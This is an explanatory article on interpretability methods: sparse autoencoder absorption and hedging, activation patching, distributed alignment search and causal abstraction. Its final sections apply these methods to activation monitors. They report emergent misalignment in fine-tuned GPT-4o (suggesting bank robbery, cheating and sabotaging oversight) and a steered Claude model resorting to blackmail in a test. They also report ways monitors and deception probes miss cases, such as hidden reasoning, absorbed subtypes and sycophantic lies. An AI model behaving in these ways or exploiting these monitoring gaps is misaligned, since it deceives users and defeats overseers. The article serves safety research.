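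One experiment used data generated from five perpendicular features, with two active on average and the first correlated with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away. Its latents for the other four features each took in some of the first feature, or a negative amount of it when the correlations were negative. Similarly, an SAE latent for French poetry in a language model might include some "negative Harry Potter", even though the model doesn't relate the two that way.

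A larger test had 50 features, with 11 active on average. When L0 was limited to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had an error of 4.88. Choosing the dictionary with the lower error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also produced mixed latents but left many others correct.

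Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their decoder directions become more alike. The average absolute cosine between pairs of these directions should then rise when L0 is wrong, and in their toy data it was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that value.

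Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Karvonen and colleagues had recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, much existing work relied on latents that were more mixed than necessary. But their measure was nearly flat over a wide range in one of the models, so it is better for ruling out very low values than for finding the best one. There is also only one correct L0 if there is one correct list of features. If a network uses both "base64" and "base64 digits", a single token could count as having one active feature or two.

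### Checking whether the dictionary is at fault

Absorption comes from the pressure to use few latents, and hedging comes from the pressure to reconstruct activations accurately, so their observable effects differ. Most of the differences in this table come from the comparison in *Feature Hedging*.

| Check | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Which features have latents | Both the general and the specific one | Only one of the two |
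| Encoder and decoder | They differ, as in the "short" latent, which reads one feature and writes two | They contain much the same mixture |
| Adding latents | More gaps in the general latent | The second feature can move to a latent of its own |
| Allowing more latents to fire | Fewer gaps | Less mixing, if L0 was too low |
| Probing the network's activations | Detects the general feature in the gaps | Detects each feature without the other |

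Suppose a latent fires on most words starting with S but not on "short". The network might treat "short" differently, which would count against a shared abstraction. A researcher can test this by training a probe on other words starting with S and applying it to "short". If the probe fails, the network may well treat "short" differently. If it succeeds, the next step is to find which other latents write the probe's direction and ablate that component to check whether the network uses it, as in the experiment with latent 1085.

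The opposite question is whether a latent that responds to rivers and boats reflects a property they share. Adding latents helps answer it, but a split alone isn't enough, because real abstractions split too. In the hedging example, the new latents' directions should be perpendicular, whereas those of the two base64 latents kept a shared component.

Zhang and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of 0.94 between the encoders and decoders of their SAEs and concluded that hedging didn't explain their results. But according to Chanin and colleagues, hedging affects the encoder and decoder in the same way, so we would expect a high cosine similarity when hedging occurs. A low cosine similarity may indicate absorption, though an encoder may also differ from its decoder because this reduces interference from other features.

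Absorption and hedging don't apply directly to neurons, because neurons aren't trained to reconstruct activations with as few active units as possible. If an MLP neuron responds to most female names but not to "Lily", we should look for the reason in the network. Comparing a latent with nearby neurons may therefore help show whether a gap in the latent's responses comes from the dictionary.

### Remedies and their costs

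Shrinking the dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging, and enlarging it does the opposite. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their early latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, and that reconstruction would be worse if a general latent failed to fire on "short". But the first few levels are in effect small dictionaries, so they also hedge.

Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors should cancel in the right proportion. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance them by giving each level of a Matryoshka SAE its own weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the features almost perfectly.

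The modified Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B had five levels and multiplied the weight by 0.75 at each step inwards, so the smallest level had a weight of about 0.32. It did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests and still had little absorption. But one weight per level can't always balance every group of features, because different groups need different amounts of correction.

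One of those tests, targeted probe perturbation, has since turned out to be unreliable. It checks whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran it five times on the same SAE, removing 50 latents each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of 23% of their mean. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs scored worse the longer they trained. A related test, spurious correlation removal, had similar problems. Both tests had supplied part of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts well. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, so the finding that Matryoshka SAEs have less absorption is unaffected, but the case for their wider advantages is now weaker.

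Another approach is to let each latent have more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, group directions together and limit the number of active groups. One group can then fire on every month, while the values inside it show which month it is. In Mistral-7B, a single group represented the twelve months as a complete ring in calendar order.

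These SAEs had less absorption than ordinary ones on both GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. With matched budgets on GPT-2, they also had less absorption for families of concepts, but they reconstructed activations less accurately. A group of latents that fires on all cases of a concept is a better candidate for a shared abstraction than a single latent that misses some. But a group could also collect features that merely tend to occur together, which would reintroduce hedging at the group level.

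Much of the evidence about absorption still comes from the task of identifying a word's first letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, uses the same task. The task is convenient because every word has a known first letter, and many of the specific latents that cause gaps respond to just one word. For a concept such as sarcasm, people may disagree about which passages should activate the general latent, which makes it harder to distinguish a gap caused by absorption from a passage that was never sarcastic.

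## Causal tests: does the network use the unit in the same way for every concept

Two units can fire on the same words but affect a network's output differently. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner described such a pair in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's series of preliminary research notes. The units were latents of a cross-layer transcoder, a dictionary trained to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute. Both fired on the word "green", had similar top-activating examples and promoted similar tokens, and both were active when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it.

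Of the two latents, the one that had changed the answer fed latents in later layers for naming colours, and the other fed later latents for hex codes, which specify colours on web pages. Suppressing this second latent changed the model's answer for the hex value of green from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

They then collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike, with only one in each group affecting the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from the top examples alone. Adding the tokens that each latent promotes improved this only to 0.446, but adding the later connections instead improved it to 0.381. All three together gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and top examples were bound to do badly on latents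 picked for looking alike, but the connections clearly contained information that the examples lacked.

Among several latents related to desperation, the same method picked out one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it. Amplifying that latent made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario, but amplifying the others did not.

When a unit responds to two concepts, later layers may use it differently for each. The unit's connections suggest where to look for a difference, but a researcher has to change the unit and observe the effects to find out whether there is one.

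### What ablation leaves open

The simplest change is to remove the unit's contribution. In the earlier example, a mixed river-and-dentistry neuron helped one later neuron promote "ferry" and another promote "filling". Setting the mixed neuron to zero takes each later neuron from 0.5 to 0 in its own kind of passage, which weakens both predictions equally. Ablating a neuron for things that span a gap could have the same effect in both subjects, so this test may not distinguish the two kinds of neuron.

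Ablation can show that a network uses a concept, but not how it uses it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) explains this limit by treating an ablation experiment as a test of a very small model of the network. This model has an input, an output and a switch for whether the concept has been erased, but nothing that represents the values the concept can take.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that some components of language models are normally inactive but compensate when a researcher ablates another component. Ablating a unit may therefore hardly change the output even if the network normally uses that unit to produce it.

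### Swapping values and comparing with an algorithm

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher records a unit's activation on a source input and copies it into the same unit during a run on a base input. Suppose the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the base is "The Colosseum is in". If the copied activation changes the answer from Rome to Paris, the unit probably carries information about which city to name.

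If a neuron's activation is 8 on both a passage about a river bridge and one about a dental bridge, swapping the activations changes nothing, whatever the neuron represents. A passage about a ferry is a better source. If the neuron tracks things that span a gap, its activation on the ferry passage is low, and copying that value into the dental passage should make "abutment" less likely. If the neuron merely responds to rivers and teeth, its activation on the ferry passage is also about 8, and copying it changes nothing.

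Causal abstraction makes this kind of prediction precise. Geiger and colleagues compare a network with a simpler algorithm that a person can understand. An alignment assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own part of the network, with no overlaps, and specifies which activations there correspond to which values of the variable. The alignment may ignore the rest of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that the alignment covers,

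translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

One example task uses two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results.

| Input | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle; triangle, square | Match | No match | False |
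| Source: square, triangle; triangle, triangle | No match | Match | False |
| Base with the first result from the source | No match | No match | True |

If some neurons in a network hold the result for the first pair, copying their activations from source to base should make the network output "true", even though it outputs "false" for each input on its own. We would have no reason to expect this from a network that had only memorised the answers. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

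The alignment doesn't allow overlaps, which is a problem when neurons are polysemantic, since one neuron may help to represent several variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a reversible change of coordinates before the alignment. They call the new coordinates modular features if each can be changed separately, meaning that changes to different features can be made in any order and a second change to the same feature overwrites the first.

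One of their examples is a network that checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It stores them in two neurons, rotated by 20°:

first neuron = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

second neuron = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is 1 only if undoing the rotation gives two numbers that sum to 2. Suppose x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1 in the base input, and both are 1 in the source input. Replacing the base's x₁ with the source's should change the output from 0 to 1. But copying the first neuron's value gives a sum of about 2.2, which no real input produces, and the output stays at 0. Copying the value along the direction that holds x₁ gives a sum of exactly 2, and the output becomes 1. Swapping a polysemantic neuron may therefore fail only because the researcher used the wrong coordinates.

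The two readings of a polysemantic unit can be written as two algorithms. One has a single variable, such as "spans a gap", that affects the output in the same way for rivers and for teeth, while the other has a separate variable for each subject. The two algorithms often predict the same outputs when nobody intervenes on the network, but they predict different outputs when the unit's value for one subject is replaced with its value for another.

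### Learning which direction to swap

Nobody tells the researcher which coordinates to use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. In its simplest form it looks for a single direction a, of length one, and makes this change to the base activation b using the source activation s:

new b = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This replaces the base's value along a with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged. DAS performs the swap on many pairs of inputs, measures the probability the network then gives to the output the hypothesis predicts, and adjusts a to increase that probability. The network's weights stay fixed.

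Suppose we want to know whether a language model represents grammatical number the same way in two types of sentence. One type has a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "The key to the old cabinets", and the other has a relative clause, as in "The key that the guards lost". The numbers below are invented.

We train DAS on the prepositional sentences only, at the last word before the verb, and it finds the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A singular base has the activation (−3, −4, 2), whose value along this direction is −5. A plural source has the activation (3, 4, 1), whose value is 5. Replacing the base's value with the source's adds 10 times the direction to the base and gives (3, 4, 2). The first two coordinates now match the plural source, while the third, which might encode what the sentence is about, is unchanged. The model should then give "are" a higher probability than "is".

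In relative clauses, the same model might encode number along (0.8, −0.6, 0) instead. A singular would then be at (−4, 3, 6) and a plural at (4, −3, 5). Both have a value of 0 along the direction we learned, so swapping those values changes nothing, even though the model still represents number in these sentences.

The next table gives the fraction of swaps that make the model prefer the source's verb form, for a network with one shared representation of number and a network with two separate ones.

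| Direction swapped | Shared network: prepositional | Shared network: relative | Separate network: prepositional | Separate network: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, learned on prepositional sentences | 92% | 85% | 92% | 4% |
| Number, learned on relative clauses | 83% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Tense | 3% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Random | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A convenient summary is the transfer ratio, with the random direction as the baseline:

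transfer ratio = (success on the other type − random) / (success on the training type − random)

For the direction learned on prepositional sentences, this ratio is (85 − 2) / (92 − 2) = 0.92 in the shared network and (4 − 2) / (92 − 2) = 0.02 in the separate network. Without the 90% for relative clauses in the separate network, the 4% could mean that the network doesn't represent grammatical number at this position in relative clauses at all, or that one direction is too simple to capture it.

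Transfer may be high only because DAS found a direction that promotes the word "are". The tense and random directions don't test this possibility, so the swap also has to be tried on sentences that continue with "has" or "have". If it fails there, the two sentence types share only a mechanism for promoting one output, as with the neuron for "John".

### Transfer between English constructions

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) ran a test of this design on real models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so nothing needs to follow the verb. "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after the verb a gap. They have long argued that questions, relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked")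 and several other constructions share this structure, even though they look quite different.

The researchers built matched pairs of sentences for seven constructions. They trained one-dimensional DAS on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at every layer and at each position from the filler onwards. A successful swap makes a model treat a sentence without a filler as if it had one, and so end the sentence after the verb. To test transfer, they trained on all but one construction and evaluated on the one left out.

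The experiment also had two controls. The first was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The second compared verbs that need an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". It has the same predicted continuations as the main task, so it tests whether the direction just promotes a full stop. In single-clause sentences, transfer to the left-out constructions was significantly higher than transfer to either control at every position.

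The size of the transfer varied a lot. The researchers fitted a regression to how much each swap raised the log-odds of the predicted continuation. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the coefficients imply the following averages. "Who" and "what" indicate whether the missing object is a person or a thing.

| Position | Trained construction, same filler | New construction, same filler | Trained construction, "who" and "what" exchanged |
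|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Article | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 |
| Noun | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 |

On this scale, about half of the effect transfers to a new construction at the filler, and 94% transfers at the verb. The constructions seem to converge on a common representation by the point where the model must predict whether the sentence can end. But at three of the four positions, swapping "who" and "what" reduces the effect more than changing the construction does. Linguistic theory doesn't predict this, because both words leave the same kind of gap. So the direction captures something the constructions share, but it doesn't exactly match the linguists' concept.

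Directions learned from common constructions also tended to work on others, while rare constructions tended to depend on directions learned elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that a model sees rare constructions too seldom to develop separate mechanisms for them. A notable exception is relative clauses, which were the most common construction in their sample (504 cases in 16,622 sentences) but transferred poorly to the others. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), which studies how models learn these dependencies, also describes a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally.

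The same directions worked much less well across clauses. A direction learned on "who the man liked" also worked on the first words of "who the nurse said that the man liked", but its effect weakened at "said" and had only partly recovered by the last verb. All the sentences came from templates, so we don't know how far the results hold for ordinary writing.

### Transfer between languages and tasks

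In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked whether Llama 2 7B has one representation of a concept such as "book" or one for each language. They used one prompt for translating "book" from German to Italian and another for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

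Copying at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to 16 tended to change it to "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers changed it to "book" in Italian. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept was present at that position, and a researcher could change one without the other.

This could still happen if the model had a separate translation circuit for every pair of languages. So the researchers copied activations from the word to be translated instead, and averaged them over prompts in which "book" appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. If each activation is a common concept part plus a language part, then

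average = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives. If the two are inseparable, the average should be a muddle. The average in fact made the model more likely to produce the right Chinese word than an activation from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement didn't come merely from smoothing out noise. Six other models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 2B, gave similar results.

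This is good evidence for a shared representation of simple nouns. It is weaker evidence about any particular unit. Dumas and colleagues copied whole activation vectors, so a neuron that fires on "book" in five languages might contribute little to the result. They also didn't test concepts that exist in only one language.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied individual latents in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had the model complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same latents for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other latents represented the output language. Replacing the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms made the model produce a word like "little" in the appropriate language. Replacing the latents for "small" with latents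 for "hot" made it produce the word for "cold". Some of these interventions used activations well above their natural strength, so they are a weaker test than swapping in values the model itself had produced.

The same paper describes a latent whose top-activating passages would be puzzling on their own. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the latent responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promoted answers ending in 5. It also fired on tables of astronomical measurements and on citations of scientific journals. One citation was to volume 36 of *Polymer*, which publishes a volume a year. Counting 36 years from 1959 gives 1995, so the model was again adding a 6 to a 9. Intervening on the latent shifted the predicted digit there too, as expected from its role in addition.

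The causal evidence supports a single description of the latent, that it fires wherever the model has to add such numbers. A description based on subject matter would have to list sums, star tables and bibliographies separately, because they have no obvious subject in common. The single description covers all three and predicts that the latent will also fire in other texts that require the same addition.

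### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A successful swap might not use the network's normal mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

Information about x reaches the output through h₃. The unit h₁ tracks x but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ is connected but is zero for every input. Suppose we swap the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the swap doesn't change h₃. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from h₁, which has no effect on the output, and writes it to h₂, which is normally zero.

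Such combinations are easy to find in an MLP. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activations have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues gave the model sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop as John is giving something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They looked for the information about which name comes first, and measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the swap reversed the preference on average.

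| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction of the MLP kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP learned. This weakens the argument that the MLP really does contain the information, in two directions whose effects normally cancel.

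*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, objects that the test for disconnected parts also rejects correct answers. Even h₃, the unit that everyone agrees carries the signal, has a component along which changes cancel out in the output. Without that component, swapping x = 5 into x = 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would fail the test.

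Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP swap changed which name the model chose only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained on one pair can learn to return the source's answer. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on others.

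The reply is convincing about the experiment on facts, but it doesn't remove the problem. In the experiment on names, the MLP direction still had an effect when tested on new names, places and sentence templates. The 46.7% effect is not negligible, because three components that each shift the preference by nearly half could together reverse it. A dormant pathway can therefore transfer to new cases, so a transfer test needs further checks. Two useful checks are swapping the whole component and running the test in the residual stream, which all information at that position has to pass through. If the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, that is a reason to look more closely, though h₃ shows that it doesn't prove an illusion.

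### Maps that fit anything

DAS uses straight directions, but causal abstraction doesn't require them. Geiger and colleagues also allow curved changes of coordinates, in case networks store some features that way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any network with any algorithm. In an experiment on the same task with two names, the paper's maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

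A high score with such a map is evidence about the map, not the network. Someone could "find" a variable for municipal services that unites ferries and fluoride, just as we could invent a description for them by hand. Restricting the test to simple maps relies on an assumption about how networks store information, and Makelov and colleagues' result with random weights shows that even a single direction can mislead.

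Testing whether a map transfers to a new subject gives some protection that a simple map alone does not. If a researcher fits the map on rivers and then applies it to dentistry without refitting, the map has had no chance to learn dentistry. The protection is weaker when the two subjects are similar, because a flexible map trained on a hundred sentence templates may well fit another one. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights shows how much success the method can produce without anything the network has learned.

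### Swaps that change too much

A swap can produce the predicted change but also disturb other things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *RAVEL* to measure this. Suppose a researcher tries to change only the country that a model associates with Paris, using Tokyo as the source. The model's answers should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, and the isolation score measures how often the others stay the same. Copying Tokyo's entire representation would produce a very high cause score but a very low isolation score.

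Isolation matters when testing for shared abstractions because a swap that changes many features at once transfers easily. If our number direction also carries tense and the subject's identity, swapping it may work in both sentence types only because it imports most of the source sentence. Suppose the swap changes the verb's number in 85% of cases but leaves tense intact in only 60%. We would have found a region that contains number, but the transfer would not yet show that number itself is shared.

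Huang and colleagues trained a version of DAS to change one attribute while preserving the rest. It performed best of the methods they compared on Llama 2 7B. But changing only one attribute isn't always the right goal. If an intervention changes a city's country to Japan, a model that also changes the continent to Asia may be reasoning correctly from the new country. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand which other attributes should change too.

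### An order for the tests

DAS searches for the best direction, which may not match the polysemantic neuron or latent being studied. The tests should therefore swap the unit's own value as well as a learned direction. If the direction transfers across concepts but the unit's value doesn't, the network has a shared abstraction but the unit is a poor measure of it.

1. **Hypothesis.** Name the property, the values it can take and the output that each swap should produce. Write down the rival prediction from separate variables too, and drop any swap for which the two agree.
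2. **Held-out concepts.** Choose some of the unit's concepts for fitting and keep the others entirely out of it. New sentences about the same concepts are not enough.
3. **Success within each concept.** Confirm that some direction at this location works for every concept, fitting a separate one for each if necessary.
4. **Transfer.** Apply the unit and each direction to the other concepts without refitting, in both directions, and include outputs that don't use the same words.
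5. **Isolation.** Measure what else the swap changes, against a list made in advance.
6. **Controls.** Repeat the test with random and unrelated directions, with the whole component, and on a network with random weights.

The conclusions apply only to the concepts and kinds of text tested. A unit could pass the test for rivers and teeth and still have a third, rarer use that the test didn't cover.

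| Outcome | What a researcher may conclude |
|---|---|
| High transfer and isolation, with controls near zero | The network uses one property for these concepts |
| Success within each concept but no transfer | Separate mechanisms at this location, as in incidental sharing |
| Partial transfer | A shared part together with parts specific to each concept |
| Transfer in one direction only | One concept may rely on machinery built for the other, or one learned direction may include too much specific detail |
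| High transfer but poor isolation | The swap moves more than the property, so the shared part is still unidentified |
| Failure within a concept | Nothing yet: the location, the layer or the assumption of a straight direction may be wrong |
| Success in a network with random weights | Nothing about what the network learned, unless the trained network does much better |

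## What each reading implies for monitoring

Causal tests are slow, so someone who only needs an alarm may want to skip them. The simplest monitor reads one unit while a model runs and raises an alarm when the unit's activation passes a threshold. Such monitors matter more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

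A monitor's recall is the share of harmful messages that raise an alarm, and its precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful messages.

### False alarms

Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 messages ask for help with an investment scam. A unit fires on 9 of them, but also on 1,000 messages about dentistry, so it raises 1,009 alarms:

recall = 9 / 10 = 90%

precision = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

Suppose a unit fires on 90% of scam messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million messages that include 10 scams, it would produce about 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. This problem would be hard to see in a test on 1,000 scam messages and 1,000 random harmless ones, which would produce about 900 true alarms and one false one. For half of the alarms in the million messages to be true, the unit could fire on only 9 harmless messages, or about one in 111,000.

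If the unit responds to both scams and dentistry because of incidental sharing, the false alarms will be about dentistry, and a filter for dental words could remove most of them. But we would have no reason to expect the unit to fire on other kinds of deception, such as a coding agent claiming to have run a test when it hadn't.

If the unit instead represents deception in general, it may well fire on the coding agent, even if nobody anticipated that case. It should also fire on poker bluffs, plans for surprise parties and the villains of novels. If 1,000 of the million messages contain harmless deception of this kind, the monitor again raises 1,009 alarms, with the same precision. A filter for one topic won't remove these false alarms, because the property they share is the one the unit detects. The monitor needs other information, such as whether the text is fiction or whether the person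 deceived stands to lose money.

A higher threshold can help with incidental sharing if the unrelated topic activates the unit more weakly. It also makes a unit's description more trustworthy, since Tigges and colleagues could describe strong firings more precisely than weak ones. But at the positive end, the neurons they studied have most of their effect in a range that begins at the top 3% of activations. In a message of 100 tokens, a neuron has about a 95% chance of reaching that range at least once if the tokens are independent, so an alarm needs a far higher threshold. With a unit for deception, raising the threshold may also remove a discreet scam and keep a villain's speech, because the speech can be a more blatant case of deception.

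A neuron that always contributes the same thing to the output can still cause false alarms. The "John" neuron promotes a single name, but a monitor for password cracking that relied on it would go off on questions about the Gospels. So we can't infer how many alarms would be false from Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once.

### Missed cases

Suppose a large dictionary has separate latents for investment scams, romance scams and fake invoices. If 40 of 100 scams are about investments, a monitor that uses only the investment latent has a recall of 40%. Any test with a reasonable mix of scams would reveal the low recall, and raising an alarm when any of the three latents fires would fix it.

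Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent seems to cover everything. For example, a general scam latent might fire on 95 of 100 scams, while a more specific latent has absorbed the other 5, which involve gift cards.

| Harmful cases | Number | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card scams | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Other scams | 95 | 95 | 100% |
| All | 100 | 95 | 95% |

If gift cards later feature in half of all scams, recall will fall to 50%, although neither the model nor the monitor has changed. A small test beforehand would probably not reveal the problem. A random sample of 20 scams has a 36% chance of containing no gift-card scams, and one miss out of 20 looks like ordinary noise. To be 95% confident that recall on a subtype is above 90%, we would need to test 29 cases of that subtype and miss none.

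The table summarises the errors and the remedies.

| Reading | Typical false alarms | Typical misses | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared abstraction | Harmless cases of the common property | Harm that lacks the property | A separate signal for context or intent |
| Incidental sharing | The unrelated concept | Kinds of harm outside the mixture | A second unit with a different unrelated concept |
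| Splitting | Few from other subtypes | All the other subtypes | An alarm on any latent in the family |
| Absorption | No particular kind | The absorbed subtype | The absorbing latent, or a probe |

### One latent for a misaligned persona

The strongest evidence that a single latent can track misbehaviour across domains comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

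To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using pre-training text. They measured each latent's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 latents and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

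The most effective latent was number 10, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" latent. It fired on the speech of morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that try to get a model to ignore its safety training by asking it to play a character. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. In both cases, they limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

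The increase in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, but this is partly due to selection, because Wang and colleagues had picked the latent for its increase in some of those same misaligned copies. Two other results are more persuasive. In copies trained on mixtures of good and bad data, the latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, even though those copies still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

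The latent behaves much like a shared abstraction, since it responds to one sort of character in many settings and has a similar effect in copies of the model trained on very different subjects. But these results show only that it can be used to detect a changed model, not that it can identify a harmful message. The comparison averages over many answers and requires the original model. If the latent were used to flag single messages, it would presumably flag any request for help with a villain's dialogue.

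A single latent doesn't cover all misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues steered with one latent, the model made more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. The ten latents they linked to emergent misalignment had directions that were more alike than those of random latents but not identical, so a monitor for emergent misalignment should read several of them. They also note that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a model could reliably detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief.

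In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open-weight models. Steering with a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misaligned answers. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the persona interpretation but also suggests fiction will be a major source of false alarms.

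If such latents exist before any harmful fine-tuning, a developer can set up the monitor in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. It extracts the persona directions from a model before any misaligned copy exists and compares intervening on them with intervening on equally large random sets of directions. Without that control, we couldn't tell whether the effects were specific to the persona directions or would be similar for any set of directions that large.

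### Do deception probes transfer?

Deception is a harder case because lies come in many forms. Researchers usually look for it with linear probes. If models represent all deception the same way, a probe trained on one kind of lie should detect the others.

Testing a lie-detection probe on a new subject shows whether it depends on the subject, but not whether it detects lying in general. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, science or history and tested each probe on the other two subjects. Every probe separated the lies from the honest answers perfectly. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

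*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a wider range of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statements worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. They also failed on "expectation-inverted" lies, where the set-up reverses the usual expectation of a true answer.

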